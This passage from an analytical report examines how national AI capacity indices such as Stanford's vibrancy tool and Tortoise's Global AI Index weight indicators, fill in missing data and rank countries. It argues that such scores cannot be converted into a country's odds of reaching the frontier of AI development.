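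The Innovation sub-index, which comes closest to measuring capacity, uses the same default weights but only two pillars. Internet speed therefore counts for even more there, making up about 11% of the 2023 score, compared with 8% for notable models. Someone trying to predict the next frontier developer would be very unlikely to give home broadband speed more weight than notable models.

AI Spectrum India's *India Ranks Third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* counts 23 indicators in the 2025 release. The average indicator therefore makes up 4.3% of the total, up from 2.6% in the 2024 version, which had 39 indicators with a weight above zero, so each choice of what to include matters more.

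### Weight and influence

National strategies probably have little effect on the order of most countries in Stanford's ranking, despite the indicator's weight in the table. A country with a strategy scores 100 on the indicator and a country without one scores 0. Most of the 36 countries probably have one, so each of them gets the same 4.4 points and their order relative to one another doesn't change. The rare country without a strategy loses 4.4 points, which is a lot when only nine points separated third place from tenth in 2023.

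The private investment indicator widens the American lead but does very little to separate the countries below the top two. The United States gets the full 3.6 points, China gets about 0.4, and every other country gets less than China.

An indicator's stated weight can therefore differ considerably from its influence on the results. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings: voodoo or science?*, proposed measuring influence by how much of the variation in total scores a single indicator can account for. They applied this measure to six composite indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university league tables, and often found large differences between stated weight and influence. One reason is that some indicators vary more than others. Another is that indicators are correlated, so a country's score on one partly predicts its scores on the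 rest.

The Global AI Index is a good place to see the second effect because *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) gives both the weights Tortoise Media used in 2023 and the correlations between the index's seven parts across 62 countries. If we assume that all seven parts vary equally across countries, we can use these figures to estimate how much of the variation in total scores each part accounts for by itself, by squaring the part's correlation with the total.

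| Part of the Global AI Index | Weight in 2023 | Variation in totals it accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 26% | 92% |
| Commercial ecosystem | 24% | 83% |
| Talent | 15% | 65% |
| Development | 14% | 81% |
| Infrastructure | 11% | 49% |
| Operating environment | 6% | 21% |
| Government strategy | 4% | 22% |

The right-hand column adds up to far more than 100% because the parts overlap. Development has little more than half the weight of research, yet it tracks the totals almost as well, because countries that are strong in one are nearly always strong in the other (the correlation is 0.85). Research and the commercial ecosystem are just as closely related, at 0.86, so moving a few points of weight between them would change most countries' totals only slightly. Governments would have more to gain or lose from changes to the weights on infrastructure and the operating environment.

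Campello and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same correlations. They think that adding up closely related parts counts a shared strength twice, and that research should have been given less weight because it overlaps with the other parts, but Tortoise gave it the highest weight.

According to Campello and colleagues, Tortoise acknowledged that these weights rest on subjective assumptions. It based them partly on how complete the data were. Like Stanford, it gave less weight to indicators with many missing figures, so that it could give more to data it was confident in. Campello and colleagues consider this concern reasonable but criticise Tortoise for fixing the weights without comprehensively testing how small changes in them affect the ranking.

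Tortoise and Stanford seem to disagree about how much government policy should count. Tortoise's Global AI Index gives its whole government strategy category a weight of 4%, slightly less than Stanford gives to the existence of a strategy alone. Stanford's full policy pillar has a weight of 11%. Both sets of weights are defensible as descriptions of a national AI sector, and no fact would settle which is right.

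### Equal weights

Compilers can avoid such judgements, or appear to avoid them, by weighting everything equally. NIPFP takes a simple average of its three components to be transparent and to avoid strong assumptions about their importance. The IMF averages the indicators within each of its four dimensions and then averages the dimensions.

But the IMF's dimensions have different numbers of indicators. Digital infrastructure has 10, human capital and labour market policies has 11, innovation and economic integration has six, and regulation and ethics has two. Since each dimension counts for 25%, the number of fixed telephone lines counts for 2.5% of the total and research spending for 4.2%. A World Economic Forum survey of how well the law adapts to digital business counts for 12.5%, more than the IMF's two research indicators together. If the IMF had weighted all 29 indicators equally, the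 survey would count for 3.4%. Both methods are "equal weighting", and choosing between them is as much a judgement as anything Stanford's four experts did. The choice may not have changed the IMF's overall results much, since deriving the weights from correlations gave equivalent results.

Oxford Insights used the same approach until recently. According to UCLA, Oxford Insights weighted all indicators, dimensions and pillars equally in its 2024 edition. This can be true only within each level of the index. The 40 indicators cannot all count equally toward the final score, because they do not divide evenly among three equally weighted pillars.

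The 2025 edition does not rank countries by the simple average of their pillar scores. In the corrected table from Iida and colleagues, Denmark's six pillar scores average 80.0, Germany's 78.6 and China's 77.2, but Germany ranks sixth, China eighth and Denmark 11th. The United Arab Emirates averages 69.5 and ranks two places above Estonia, which averages 75.1.

| Country (2025 rank) | AI infrastructure | Development and diffusion | Policy capacity | Governance | Public sector adoption | Resilience |
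|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China (8) | 78.4 | 74.7 | 92.5 | 91.1 | 49.0 | 77.3 |
| Denmark (11) | 59.5 | 58.9 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 85.3 | 90.0 |
| United Arab Emirates (19) | 73.8 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 97.3 | 43.2 |
| Estonia (21) | 54.3 | 46.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 99.6 | 64.4 |

China beats Denmark only on AI infrastructure and on development and diffusion, and the Emirates beat Estonia only on the same two pillars. If the total is a weighted average of the six pillars, China and the Emirates can both score higher overall only if these two pillars together count for more than 39% of it, compared with 33% under equal weights. These pillars are also the closest to building AI, so the new edition probably gives capacity more weight than its title suggests, although most of its indicators still concern government and adoption.

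The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, consulted widely to make the method of its newer OECD.AI Index acceptable. The index has five components, which match the OECD's policy recommendations for trustworthy AI. The OECD developed it with an expert group that met eight times over two years and included experts from Stanford HAI and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It also presented the method and results to its working party on AI governance five times. Governments seem more likely to accept this process than a median of four colleagues' opinions. But the OECD does not intend the index as a country ranking, and it currently covers only member countries, which leaves out China.

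### Weights as rates of exchange

In a weighted average, an indicator's weight determines how much of it makes up for a given shortfall in another, though people usually read the weight as a statement of importance. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD and the Joint Research Centre published together, makes this point about linear averages in general. Both Stanford's team and Campello's cite it.

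Stanford's published weights and the 2023 data are enough to work out how much some indicators count relative to others. Private investment is worth up to 3.63 points over a range of about $67.22 billion, so each $1 billion adds 0.054 points. Notable models are worth up to 3.67 points, and the United States set the top of the scale with 61, so each model adds 0.060 points if the lowest country had none. One notable model is therefore worth as much as about $1.1 billion of investment, which does not seem unreasonable. But a national strategy is worth as much as 73 notable models or $81 billion of investment. Both figures are larger than the American totals, so a country with no strategy could match the United States in private investment and still not make up the lost points.

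Few people would defend that rate if asked about it directly. The four experts never had to, because they only assigned points to pillars and indicators. The rates depend on both those weights and each indicator's range, so what an index rewards can change whenever the leading country's figure does, even if a treaty fixes the weights. With American investment at $285.9 billion, the same weights would make a strategy worth $346 billion.

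Compensability follows from this, because enough strength in one area can offset any weakness in another. Under the published weights, the two supercomputer indicators are together worth 8.8 points, the same as having a national strategy and passing as many AI laws as the most active legislature. A country with no supercomputers could therefore match the score of one that leads the world in them by adopting a strategy and passing enough laws. That is tolerable in an overall picture of AI activity, which includes lawmaking. But because passing laws doesn't train models, it makes little sense when estimating a country's odds of reaching the frontier.

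Compilers can reduce compensability by replacing the arithmetic mean. Arvenia, the invented country from earlier, scored 20 on resources and 80 on research, and tied at 50 with a neighbour that scored 50 on both. The geometric mean, which WITSA uses for its alternative scores, gives Arvenia 40 and leaves the neighbour at 50. Taking the lower of the two pillars gives Arvenia 20. This lowest-score rule is closest to how a large training run works, because a developer without chips can't do one however good its researchers are. But the rule ignores everything except the weakest pillar, so a single bad figure could sharply lower a country's score, which is a serious risk in an index where many data are missing or imputed. The geometric mean is a compromise, though it also gives a country zero if any pillar is zero.

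Campello and colleagues recommend the Choquet integral, which is a weighted average with an adjustment for each pair of parts. Compilers can treat a pair as redundant, in which case strength in either part is nearly enough, or as complementary, in which case a country needs both. Suppose Arvenia's two pillars have equal weights and the adjustment has a strength of 0.4. If the pillars are redundant, the score is 0.4 times the higher pillar plus 0.3 times each:

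0.4 × 80 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 62

If they are complementary, the lower pillar takes the place of the higher one in the first term:

0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38

The balanced neighbour gets 50 either way. So this method can reward or punish lopsided countries, depending on how the compilers classify each pair.

Campello and colleagues use correlations to determine which pairs of capacities are complementary. All 21 pairs in the Global AI Index are positively correlated, so their method classifies none as complementary. This deals with double counting, but it adjusts scores in the wrong direction for estimating frontier odds. Countries with strong research usually have strong commercial sectors too, but this does not mean that a developer can manage with only one of them. Engines and wheels are perfectly correlated across working cars, and a car still needs both. Country-level correlations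 cannot show whether one capacity can replace another, because that depends on how developers build models.

### The case for adjustable weights

Stanford defends its weights mainly on the grounds that users can change them. The page for Stanford HAI's *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* describes the defaults as the team's own assessment and provides sliders for adjusting them. In Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024), Vanessa Parli, the institute's director of research, calls this feature unique among national AI indices, although Fattorini and colleagues' own comparison also lists the Global AI Index as customisable. Fattorini and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings depend heavily on the weights and advise readers to treat places outside the top few flexibly.

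Letting users set the weights works well for researchers. Anyone who thinks social media sentiment has no place in a measure of AI strength can set its weight to zero in a few seconds, and others can check the result because the data are public. The weights are also easier to criticise than those of an index that publishes only its final scores.

The sliders are less helpful to governments that need a single number, since Stanford intends users to choose their own settings and each government could choose those that suit it. They also control only the weights. A user who set every pillar except research and infrastructure to zero would get something closer to a measure of capacity, but each country's score would still depend on the leader's figures, and Arvenia could still make up for its lack of chips with research papers.

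## How much rankings move with weights, missing data and choice of index

A ranking is reliable if it changes little under different but equally defensible choices. Tortoise could have given infrastructure 12% of the total instead of 11%, Stanford could have handled missing figures differently, and a negotiator could consult another index. If such choices move a country up or down, its place partly reflects the compilers' preferences. Nobody could use an unreliable ranking to tell a 1% chance of reaching the AI frontier from a 5% chance, though even a reliable one may measure the wrong thing.

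### Random weights

Campello and colleagues tested the 2023 edition of the Global AI Index, which ranked 62 countries by a weighted sum of seven parts. They drew many sets of weights at random, giving each part a weight between 0 and 1, and ranked the countries by their totals under each set. The share of draws in which a country comes fourth, for example, is its probability of coming fourth if nothing is known about the right weights.

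They also combine the draws into one consensus ranking by counting each draw as one vote. South Korea goes above Britain if it ranks higher in more than half of the draws. A separate rule settles circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The table compares Tortoise's top ten with two of these consensus rankings. For the second, the weights vary but always keep Tortoise's order of importance, with research first and government strategy last.

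| Country | Tortoise's ranking | Random weights | Random weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| China | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | below 10 | 6 |
| Finland | 10 | 8 | below 10 |

Campello and colleagues compare rankings using the Kendall tau distance, the share of all country pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings, about 0.5 for unrelated ones and 1 for reversed ones. The distance between Tortoise's ranking and the consensus under fully random weights is about 0.30, so roughly 570 of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 countries change order.

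Random weights are a harsh test, though. They give each part of the index about 14% of the total on average, which lowers research from 26% and raises government strategy from 4%. In many draws, strategy counts for more than research, which few people would defend in a measure of AI capacity. Campello and colleagues acknowledge that fully random weights ignore expert opinion, data reliability and the relative importance of the parts.

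The version that keeps Tortoise's order is fairer, and its top four do not change. Britain's fourth place therefore depends on research and commerce counting most, which is a reasonable assumption if the question is who could build a leading model. The next few places are still very unstable. Six of the ten pairs among Canada, South Korea, Israel, Germany and Switzerland change order, about as many as a random shuffle would produce.

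The distance for the whole ranking is also surprisingly large in this version, at 0.26. If the researchers produced the ordered weights by sorting seven random numbers, the average set would be about 25%, 21%, 18%, 14%, 11%, 7% and 4%. Tortoise's own weights are almost the same, at 26%, 24%, 15%, 14%, 11%, 6% and 4%. Weights this similar should produce nearly identical rankings, but about 490 pairs are reversed. The scores lower down may be extremely close together, or something besides the weights may separate the two rankings. The reported distances may therefore overstate how much the weights alone matter.

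A much smaller change is enough to reorder some countries. When Campello and colleagues raised the weight on infrastructure from 11% to 12% and cut the weight on operating environment from 6% to 5%, Canada and South Korea swapped places. This moves a country's total by a hundredth of the difference between its scores on the two parts, so by at most one point out of 100. The two countries must therefore have been less than two points apart, and probably much less.

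Scores for research and the commercial ecosystem are closely correlated, so moving weight between them changes the ranking less than moving it between the commercial ecosystem and government strategy, which have a correlation of only 0.23.

Changing the formula while keeping Tortoise's weights has a similar effect. Campello and colleagues tried two versions of the Choquet integral, which reduces double counting between related parts of the index. In the top ten, the milder version only swaps Canada with South Korea and Israel with Germany, but its distance from Tortoise's full ranking is 0.21. The stronger version puts South Korea fourth, Britain fifth and India tenth, with a distance of 0.29. The United States, China and Singapore keep the top three places in both versions.

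Campello and colleagues recommend their consensus rankings as more robust than Tortoise's. When weights are fully random, the ranking from a typical draw is a distance of about 0.1 from the consensus and 0.25 from Tortoise's ranking. But they built the consensus from those same draws, so it should be expected to lie close to them. The comparison shows that Tortoise's ranking is unusual among all possible weightings, but it doesn't show that the ranking is a worse measure of AI capacity.

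Stanford's scores are also close together below the top. Fattorini and colleagues warn that slight changes in the weights can significantly affect ranks in the middle and lower tiers. In the 2023 ranking, the United Arab Emirates placed fifth, 0.18 points ahead of France, a gap that about three notable models would add under the published weights. They also caution that one unusual figure can make a country's rank in a given year differ from its past ranks, and they plan to offer averages over three or five years.

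### Gaps filled with the median

Compilers also choose how to handle missing data. Stanford fills gaps with the median, and it normally includes only countries with figures for at least 70% of the indicators, averaged over the last three years. It also admitted six countries below that threshold, including Russia and Saudi Arabia.

For 2023, Stanford had figures for Russia on 23 of its 42 indicators (55%). Of the 19 missing, Stanford dropped one because no country had a figure, and up to three others carry no weight. Under its own rule, Stanford must therefore have filled in at least 15 of the 38 indicators that counted, or nearly two fifths, with values that describe a typical country instead of Russia. The share for Saudi Arabia, which had figures for 24 of the 42, is almost as high.

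Russia and Saudi Arabia had much better coverage a year earlier, at 79% and 74%. Over the next year, the number of countries with figures for the five indicators on investment and newly funded companies fell from 36 to 34. Russia and Saudi Arabia are the only countries whose coverage fell far enough to easily explain the drop. If they are the missing two, Stanford scored Saudi Arabia as if it had the private AI investment of a median country, although it is one of the states most likely to finance a very large AI project.

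Coverage is also poor for several of the indicators that matter most for training a large model. All 36 countries have data on social media posts about AI and on whether they have a national strategy. But only 27 have data on supercomputers and their computing power, 25 on the concentration of AI talent and 15 on foundation models. Of the nine closely related indicators, only the one for notable models has no gaps.

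For foundation models, a missing figure probably means that a country has produced none. Only two countries had a figure for 2019, and 15 had one by 2023 as more countries began making such models. If Stanford applied its rule for missing data as written, each of the other 21 countries got the median score of the producers in 2023, and so could outscore up to seven countries that had built a foundation model. In 2019, the 34 countries without a figure would each have scored 50, because the median of two scores is halfway between them, while the producer with fewer models would have scored 0.

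These errors change scores little when one country is far ahead of the rest, because the median is then close to the bottom of the scale. They are a bigger problem for indicators measured as rates. Four indicators based on LinkedIn data (AI hiring, talent concentration, migration and gender equality) have no figures for 11 countries and together make up 9.4% of the total. If the median were in the middle of the scale on all four, each of those countries would get 4.7 points without any data to support them. That is about half of the nine-point gap between third and tenth place.

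Japan and Singapore are an example of how this affects ranks. Japan came ninth with 18.47 points and Singapore tenth with 18.15. Stanford had figures for 30 of the 42 indicators for Japan and 39 for Singapore, so it filled at least eight gaps in Japan's score and at most two in Singapore's. Japan's 0.32-point lead is therefore very weak evidence that it was really ahead.

Filling gaps with the median is a sensible way to avoid extreme mistakes, and Fattorini and colleagues prefer it partly because more complex estimates might introduce their own biases. But it can make countries with poor data look more typical than they are. A weak country gains points, while a state that kept a large computing programme off the public lists would get only a typical score for it. The team suggests that a later version could let users test other ways of filling the gaps. Without that test, it is hard to tell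 how many places in the ranking depend on this choice.

### One year, several rankings

Stanford has ranked countries for 2023 at least three times, with different results. Fattorini and colleagues published one version of their paper in September 2024 and the version that most readers cite two months later. Both cover the same 36 countries and 42 indicators.

| Country | Score for 2023, September 2024 version | Score for 2023, November 2024 version | Change |
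|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 70.78 | 70.06 | −0.72 |
| China | 36.41 | 40.17 | +3.76 |
| United Kingdom | 31.89 | 27.21 | −4.68 |
| United Arab Emirates | 28.96 | 22.72 | −6.24 |
| India | 28.16 | 25.54 | −2.62 |
| France | 27.88 | 22.54 | −5.34 |
| South Korea | 24.66 | 20.48 | −4.18 |
| Singapore | 23.28 | 18.15 | −5.13 |

China's lead over Britain nearly tripled, from 4.5 points to 13, although both sets of scores describe the same year. India overtook the Emirates, and Japan replaced Belgium in the top ten. New weights are the most likely cause. The November version adds that the experts took data coverage into account and gave less weight to pillars such as education, where Britain is strong. If the weights are the cause, the same team changed them within two months by enough to move several countries by five points or more. Both sets were presumably defensible, since the team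 chose them in good faith.

The 2025 release changed the order again, putting India seventh and Britain sixth for 2023, according to Outlook Business. Each is three places lower than in the November 2024 paper. Stanford almost certainly recalculated 2023 with the shorter list of indicators that AI Spectrum India describes, since a tool that shows several years side by side has to apply one method to all of them. Stanford was right to revise the 2023 ranking if so, because using one method makes it comparable with 2024.

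But the change of method changed India's rank for a single year by three places, almost as much as the four places it gained between 2023 and 2024 under the new method. India's published score fell from 25.54 to 21.59, so anyone comparing the two publications would have seen a lower score and a better rank. An agreement that referred to a country's place "for 2023" would also have to specify the release.

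### Seven indices compared

Different indices may give very different results for the same country. Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, compared the country scores of five indices and then added two more. The table gives the ranks of five countries in all seven.

| Index (countries ranked) | United States | China | United Kingdom | India | Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Index (83) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 32 |
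| Global AI Vibrancy Tool (36) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 32 |
| Government AI Readiness Index (183) | 1 | 23 | 5 | 45 | 21 |
| OECD Going Digital (44) | 5 | 11 | 15 | 25 | 2 |
| AI Preparedness Index (191) | 3 | 29 | 12 | 65 | 5 |
| AGILE Index (40) | 2 | 1 | 5 | 34 | not ranked |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (138) | 5 | 32 | 4 | 25 | 6 |

The difference between a country's best and worst rank is 4 places for the United States, 12 for Britain, 30 for Estonia, 31 for China and 61 for India. Only the AGILE Index, which evaluates AI governance, ranks China first. Institutes in Beijing compile it, and *AGILE Index 2025* (2025) widened its coverage from 14 countries to 40. China leads the United States in it by only 0.2 points, 70.1 to 69.9.

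Some of these spreads exaggerate the disagreement because the lists differ so much in length. A rank of 32nd puts Estonia near the bottom of Stanford's 36 countries but in the upper half of Tortoise's 83. China's worst result, 32nd out of 138, is still in the top quarter. India's worst rank, 65th in the IMF's index, is in the top 35% of a list that includes most of the world's poor countries. Relative to the length of the list, India does far worse in the AGILE Index, at 34th out of 40. Ranking only the countries that every index covers would give a better comparison.

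Most of the spread also comes from mixing indices that measure different things. Tortoise's and Stanford's indices come closest to measuring capacity, and both rank the United States first and China second. Their ranks for Britain differ by one place, though their ranks for India still differ by six. China's ranks across all the indices differ by 31 places, almost entirely because some indices measure research and investment while others measure governance, so this spread is not a reason to doubt that China can build advanced AI.

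Levy Yeyati also calculated how closely each pair of indices agrees, using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The average across pairs of the five original indices is 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index and the Global Index on Responsible AI lowers the average to 0.33, which implies that the 11 new pairs average about 0.2.

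Two pairs of indices correlate more closely than the averages suggest, Tortoise with Stanford (0.88) and Oxford Insights with the IMF (0.93). At the other extreme, Tortoise has almost no correlation with the OECD's Going Digital measure (0.05), and Stanford correlates negatively with the Global Index on Responsible AI (−0.44). The Tortoise result is unsurprising because Going Digital measures digital transformation in general, not AI specifically.

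The high correlation between Tortoise and Stanford is less impressive than it looks, because the United States is so far ahead in both. Levy Yeyati correlated scores instead of ranks, and a single extreme country can produce a high Pearson correlation by itself. Suppose that 35 countries have completely unrelated scores in two indices, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 5 points in each. Now add one country that scores 60 points above their average in both. The correlation across all 36 is

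(35/36 × 60²) / (35/36 × 60² + 35 × 5²) = 3,500 / 4,375 = 0.80

although the indices agree about nothing except the leader. The same calculation on ranks gives about 0.08. Real scores are not as unrelated as this, and China is well ahead of most countries in both indices too. But a correlation of 0.88 is compatible with a lot of disagreement about the countries below the top two.

The Oxford Insights and IMF indices probably agree so closely for a different reason. Both cover most of the world's countries, rich and poor, and both give higher scores for things that come with general development, such as internet access and competent institutions. Levy Yeyati's regressions support this. Income per head and a marker for Latin America and the Caribbean explain 39% of the variation in the Oxford Insights scores and 43% in the IMF's, but only 3% in Stanford's. Stanford's index covers few poor countries,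 which leaves less variation for another index to match. This may partly explain its low correlation of 0.32 with the IMF's index.

Levy Yeyati also compared index editions from different years: 2023 for Oxford Insights and the IMF, 2024 for Tortoise and Stanford, and 2025 for the OECD and AGILE. Levy Yeyati acknowledges these mismatches and suggests that the different score scales may also weaken the correlations. Differences in scale cannot have that effect, however, because stretching or shifting a set of scores does not change a Pearson correlation.

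The paper also gets some details wrong. It lists the United States as 17th in Stanford's tool, but a spread of 4 is possible only if the country ranked first. It also describes the tool as covering no Latin American country, although Brazil and Mexico are both included. The main finding probably still holds, because the disagreements in the table of ranks do not depend on correlations. But 0.47 is too rough an average to measure how reliable AI rankings are in general.

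The indices show mixed agreement even on the capacities needed to build a leading model, which are more relevant to frontier odds. Measures of innovation and research from six of the indices have an average correlation of 0.58. Tortoise's and Stanford's scores correlate at 0.86 for research and development, but only at 0.60 for infrastructure, which includes computing power. Stanford's research scores and the IMF's scores for innovation and economic integration are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02.

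### Stable ranks, unstable scores

The United States and China hold the top two places in every test of Tortoise's ranking and in all of Stanford's versions. This is about as solid as any result from the indices that measure capacity. Singapore's third place in Tortoise's index holds up nearly as well when the weights change, but Stanford ranks it no higher than ninth in either version for 2023. Fattorini and colleagues describe Britain and India as a fairly stable middle tier between 2017 and 2023, with France, Germany, Japan, Singapore and South Korea often trading places below them. The later revision of the 2023 ranking casts doubt even on that middle tier. One can reasonably conclude that all these countries are well behind China, but not that any one of them is ahead of another.

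A payment formula would probably use scores instead of ranks, and China's score is much less stable than its second place. China's 2023 score was 51% of the American score in Stanford's September version and 57% in the November version. The figure is 54% in the Tortoise edition that Levy Yeyati used, 83% in both the Oxford Insights and IMF indices, and just over 100% in AGILE. The last three measure readiness, preparedness or governance, but even without them, the two Stanford versions differ by six points for the same year.

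Agreement between indices would not show that they measure a country's odds of reaching the frontier, either. The Tortoise and Stanford indices both include research, private investment and AI skills, so their scores would tend to agree even if some of these had little effect on who trains the next leading model. A country that lost access to advanced chips could keep its place in both rankings until its investment and research declined.

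## Why a capacity score is not a probability

Even if every index agreed about India and nobody disputed the 21.59 points it got in Stanford's latest release, a negotiator deciding what India's restraint is worth would still have to turn that score into a probability, such as a 5% chance of reaching the frontier by 2030. That probability depends on the deadline and on the allowed lag behind the frontier, which the parties would have to settle. India's score would be the same whether the deadline were 2028 or 2040 and whether the lag were three months or a year, but its odds would be very different.

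### Scores have no unit

The crudest way to convert scores into odds is to treat the two as proportional and set the odds for the United States, which is already at the frontier, at 100%. With the scores that Outlook Business lists (78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China), China would have odds of 47% and India 27%. That looks far too low for China, whose best model is a few months behind the leader, and far too high for India. By the same method, the index from China's state institute, which 刘 describes, would give China 77% and the country it ranks third about 51%.

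Ratios between these scores mean very little, because min-max scaling gives the lowest country a score of zero even if it has some capacity. Suppose three countries have 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 AI chips. They score 0, 50 and 100. If the compilers add a fourth country with no chips, the same three score 33, 67 and 100. The ratio of the second country's score to the first's was undefined and is now two, although neither country's chip count has changed. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10 degrees, because zero on that scale does not mean no heat.

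Measuring capacity in a proper unit, such as dollars, would help only a little. Dollars have a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one country invests twice as much as another. But doubling investment from $10 million to $20 million doesn't improve a country's chance of completing a $1 billion training run, while doubling it from $600 million to $1.2 billion might change that chance completely.

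### Averages and bottlenecks

A developer needs several things at once to train a frontier model, and if any of them is missing, the others are of little use. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the capital cost of a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at $3–5 billion and its power needs at about 130 to 180 megawatts. It also lists cooling, training data, a small pool of very expensive researchers, and know-how that the leading laboratories have built up over years and that money alone does not buy.

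Take two invented countries, Norvia and Pellam, and a run that needs 100,000 chips, 200 megawatts and 400 experienced researchers.

| Input | Needed for the run | Leading country | Norvia | Pellam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 100,000 | 500,000 | 20,000 | 125,000 |
| Available power (megawatts) | 200 | 1,000 | 600 | 250 |
| Experienced researchers | 400 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 500 |

If the lowest country has none of these inputs, Norvia scores 4, 60 and 80 on a scale where the leader gets 100, and its average is 48. Pellam scores 25 on all three, so its average is 25. Norvia's average is almost double Pellam's, but only Pellam can do the run. The run is possible only if the smallest ratio of what a country has to what it needs is at least 1. That ratio is 0.2 for Norvia (chips) and 1.25 for Pellam. An average has no such cut-off, and Norvia could raise its score by doubling its researchers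 without getting any closer to the run.

The minimum is a better guide than the average, but it isn't a probability. Norvia's odds depend on how quickly it can fix its shortage. With enough money and a willing exporter, it could buy 80,000 chips within a year or two, whereas a country with plenty of chips but no experienced researchers might take much longer to fix its shortage. A country may also not find a willing exporter. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, at home and abroad, and had to accept American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The Emirates' odds therefore depend partly on decisions in Washington, which no indicator of Emirati capacity covers.

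The requirement is also not completely rigid, because good engineering can make up for some missing chips. China's state institute measures efficiency by dividing models' capability scores by the computing power used to train them. According to 刘, leading Chinese models are on average 30.4% more efficient than American ones by this measure. That probably overstates China's advantage somewhat, because capability rises more slowly than computing power, which makes smaller training runs look more efficient. But even if Norvia could manage with a quarter fewer chips, it would have less than a third of what it needed.

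Suppose a state has an even chance of securing each of four essential inputs. Averaging gives 50%. If the four are independent, the chance of securing all of them is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. They are unlikely to be fully independent, since a rich and determined state will tend to secure several together. If the state would secure either all four or none, the chance is 50%. The chance of securing all four therefore lies between about 6% and 50%, depending on how the inputs are related, and that relationship can't be worked out from separate scores.

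France and Canada score well overall but have no frontier developer. They came sixth and eighth in the 2025 Global AI Index, and France came second in the Oxford Insights ranking, ahead of China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats both as boundary cases, because the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere train and release general-purpose models but fall below the frontier on estimated computing power.

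National totals can also hide a bottleneck. The European Union plans four or five gigafactories with about 100,000 AI chips each. Their combined total would come close to the roughly 550,000 chips that Woodward and Rogoyski report for Colossus 2, a single American site. But the European chips would belong to separate consortia, and one developer could not easily use them all for one training run.

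### Capable states that do not try

Frontier odds cover what a state or its developers will do, not just what they could do:

frontier odds = chance of a serious attempt × chance of success if there is one

A state with a 5% chance of trying to reach the frontier and an 80% chance of succeeding if it tries has a 4% chance of reaching it. So does a state with a 50% chance of trying and an 8% chance of succeeding if it tries. A capacity index is at best informative about the chance of success if a state tries, so it would give these two states very different scores even though they are equally likely to reach the frontier.

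Several high-scoring countries do not seem to be aiming for the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski describe India's programme as focused on practical use, with models trained on Indian languages for health and education, and Japan's as a selective fallback that keeps the country tied into global supply chains. Both strategies are sensible, because matching last year's best model or adapting someone else's is far cheaper than competing with the leaders and may bring most of the economic benefit.

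Intentions can also change much faster than capacity. In June 2026 the United States required Anthropic to get licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Such an episode gives other states a reason to want their own frontier models, but it would not have changed any of their capacity scores that week. Woodward and Rogoyski compare it to satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States might deny access to GPS in a crisis led Europe to fund Galileo, China to build BeiDou and Russia to revive GLONASS. A ranking of space capacity might have shown that all three were able to do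 this, but not whether or when they would.

It is also hard to tell a serious attempt from an announcement. *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the start-up Cosine has signed up BT, HSBC, BAE Systems and other large companies to help design what it bills as Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Cosine plans to train the model on Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer. The companies signed memoranda of understanding, which normally impose few obligations, and the £400 million that the prime minister pledged for sovereign computing at the time is well short of the cost of one 100,000-chip cluster. This could be a sign that Britain intends to compete at the frontier or that it wants a dependable national model somewhat behind the leaders, and the two readings would give very different odds of reaching the frontier.

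### Keeping up with a leader who is also growing

A country can also improve every year and still fall further behind. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates from Epoch AI that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020. They also cite research finding that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so each dollar goes about 2.8 times as far after a year. Together, these two trends multiply the leader's effective resources by roughly 3.5 × 2.8, or 9.9, each year.

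This gives a rough way to convert a share of the leader's spending into a lag, which a ratio of scores cannot do. If a follower spends a fixed share of what the leader spends, its lag is

lag in years = ln(1 / share) / ln(9.9)

A follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader is about one year behind if it learns of every algorithmic advance as soon as the leader does, and about a year and a half behind if it learns of them a year late. The formula leaves out cheaper hardware and differences in skill, so it shouldn't be taken too literally, but the result fits Woodward and Rogoyski's judgement that a determined state can always build last year's model.

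A follower needs about 32% of the leader's spending to get within six months of it. To climb from 10% to 32% in four years while the leader's spending grew 3.5-fold a year, the follower would have to increase its own spending 4.7-fold a year, or nearly 480-fold in total. If it managed only 2.4-fold a year, the average for frontier models since 2016, its spending would grow 33-fold over the four years, but it would slip from 12 months behind the leader to 20.

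Growth at the frontier may slow. Woodward and Rogoyski think that power, capital and data may be replacing chip supply as the main limits, and a slower leader would make it cheaper for others to narrow the gap. But *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* says a frontier training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A state's odds of reaching the frontier by 2030 depend heavily on which of these happens, although its score today is the same in both cases.

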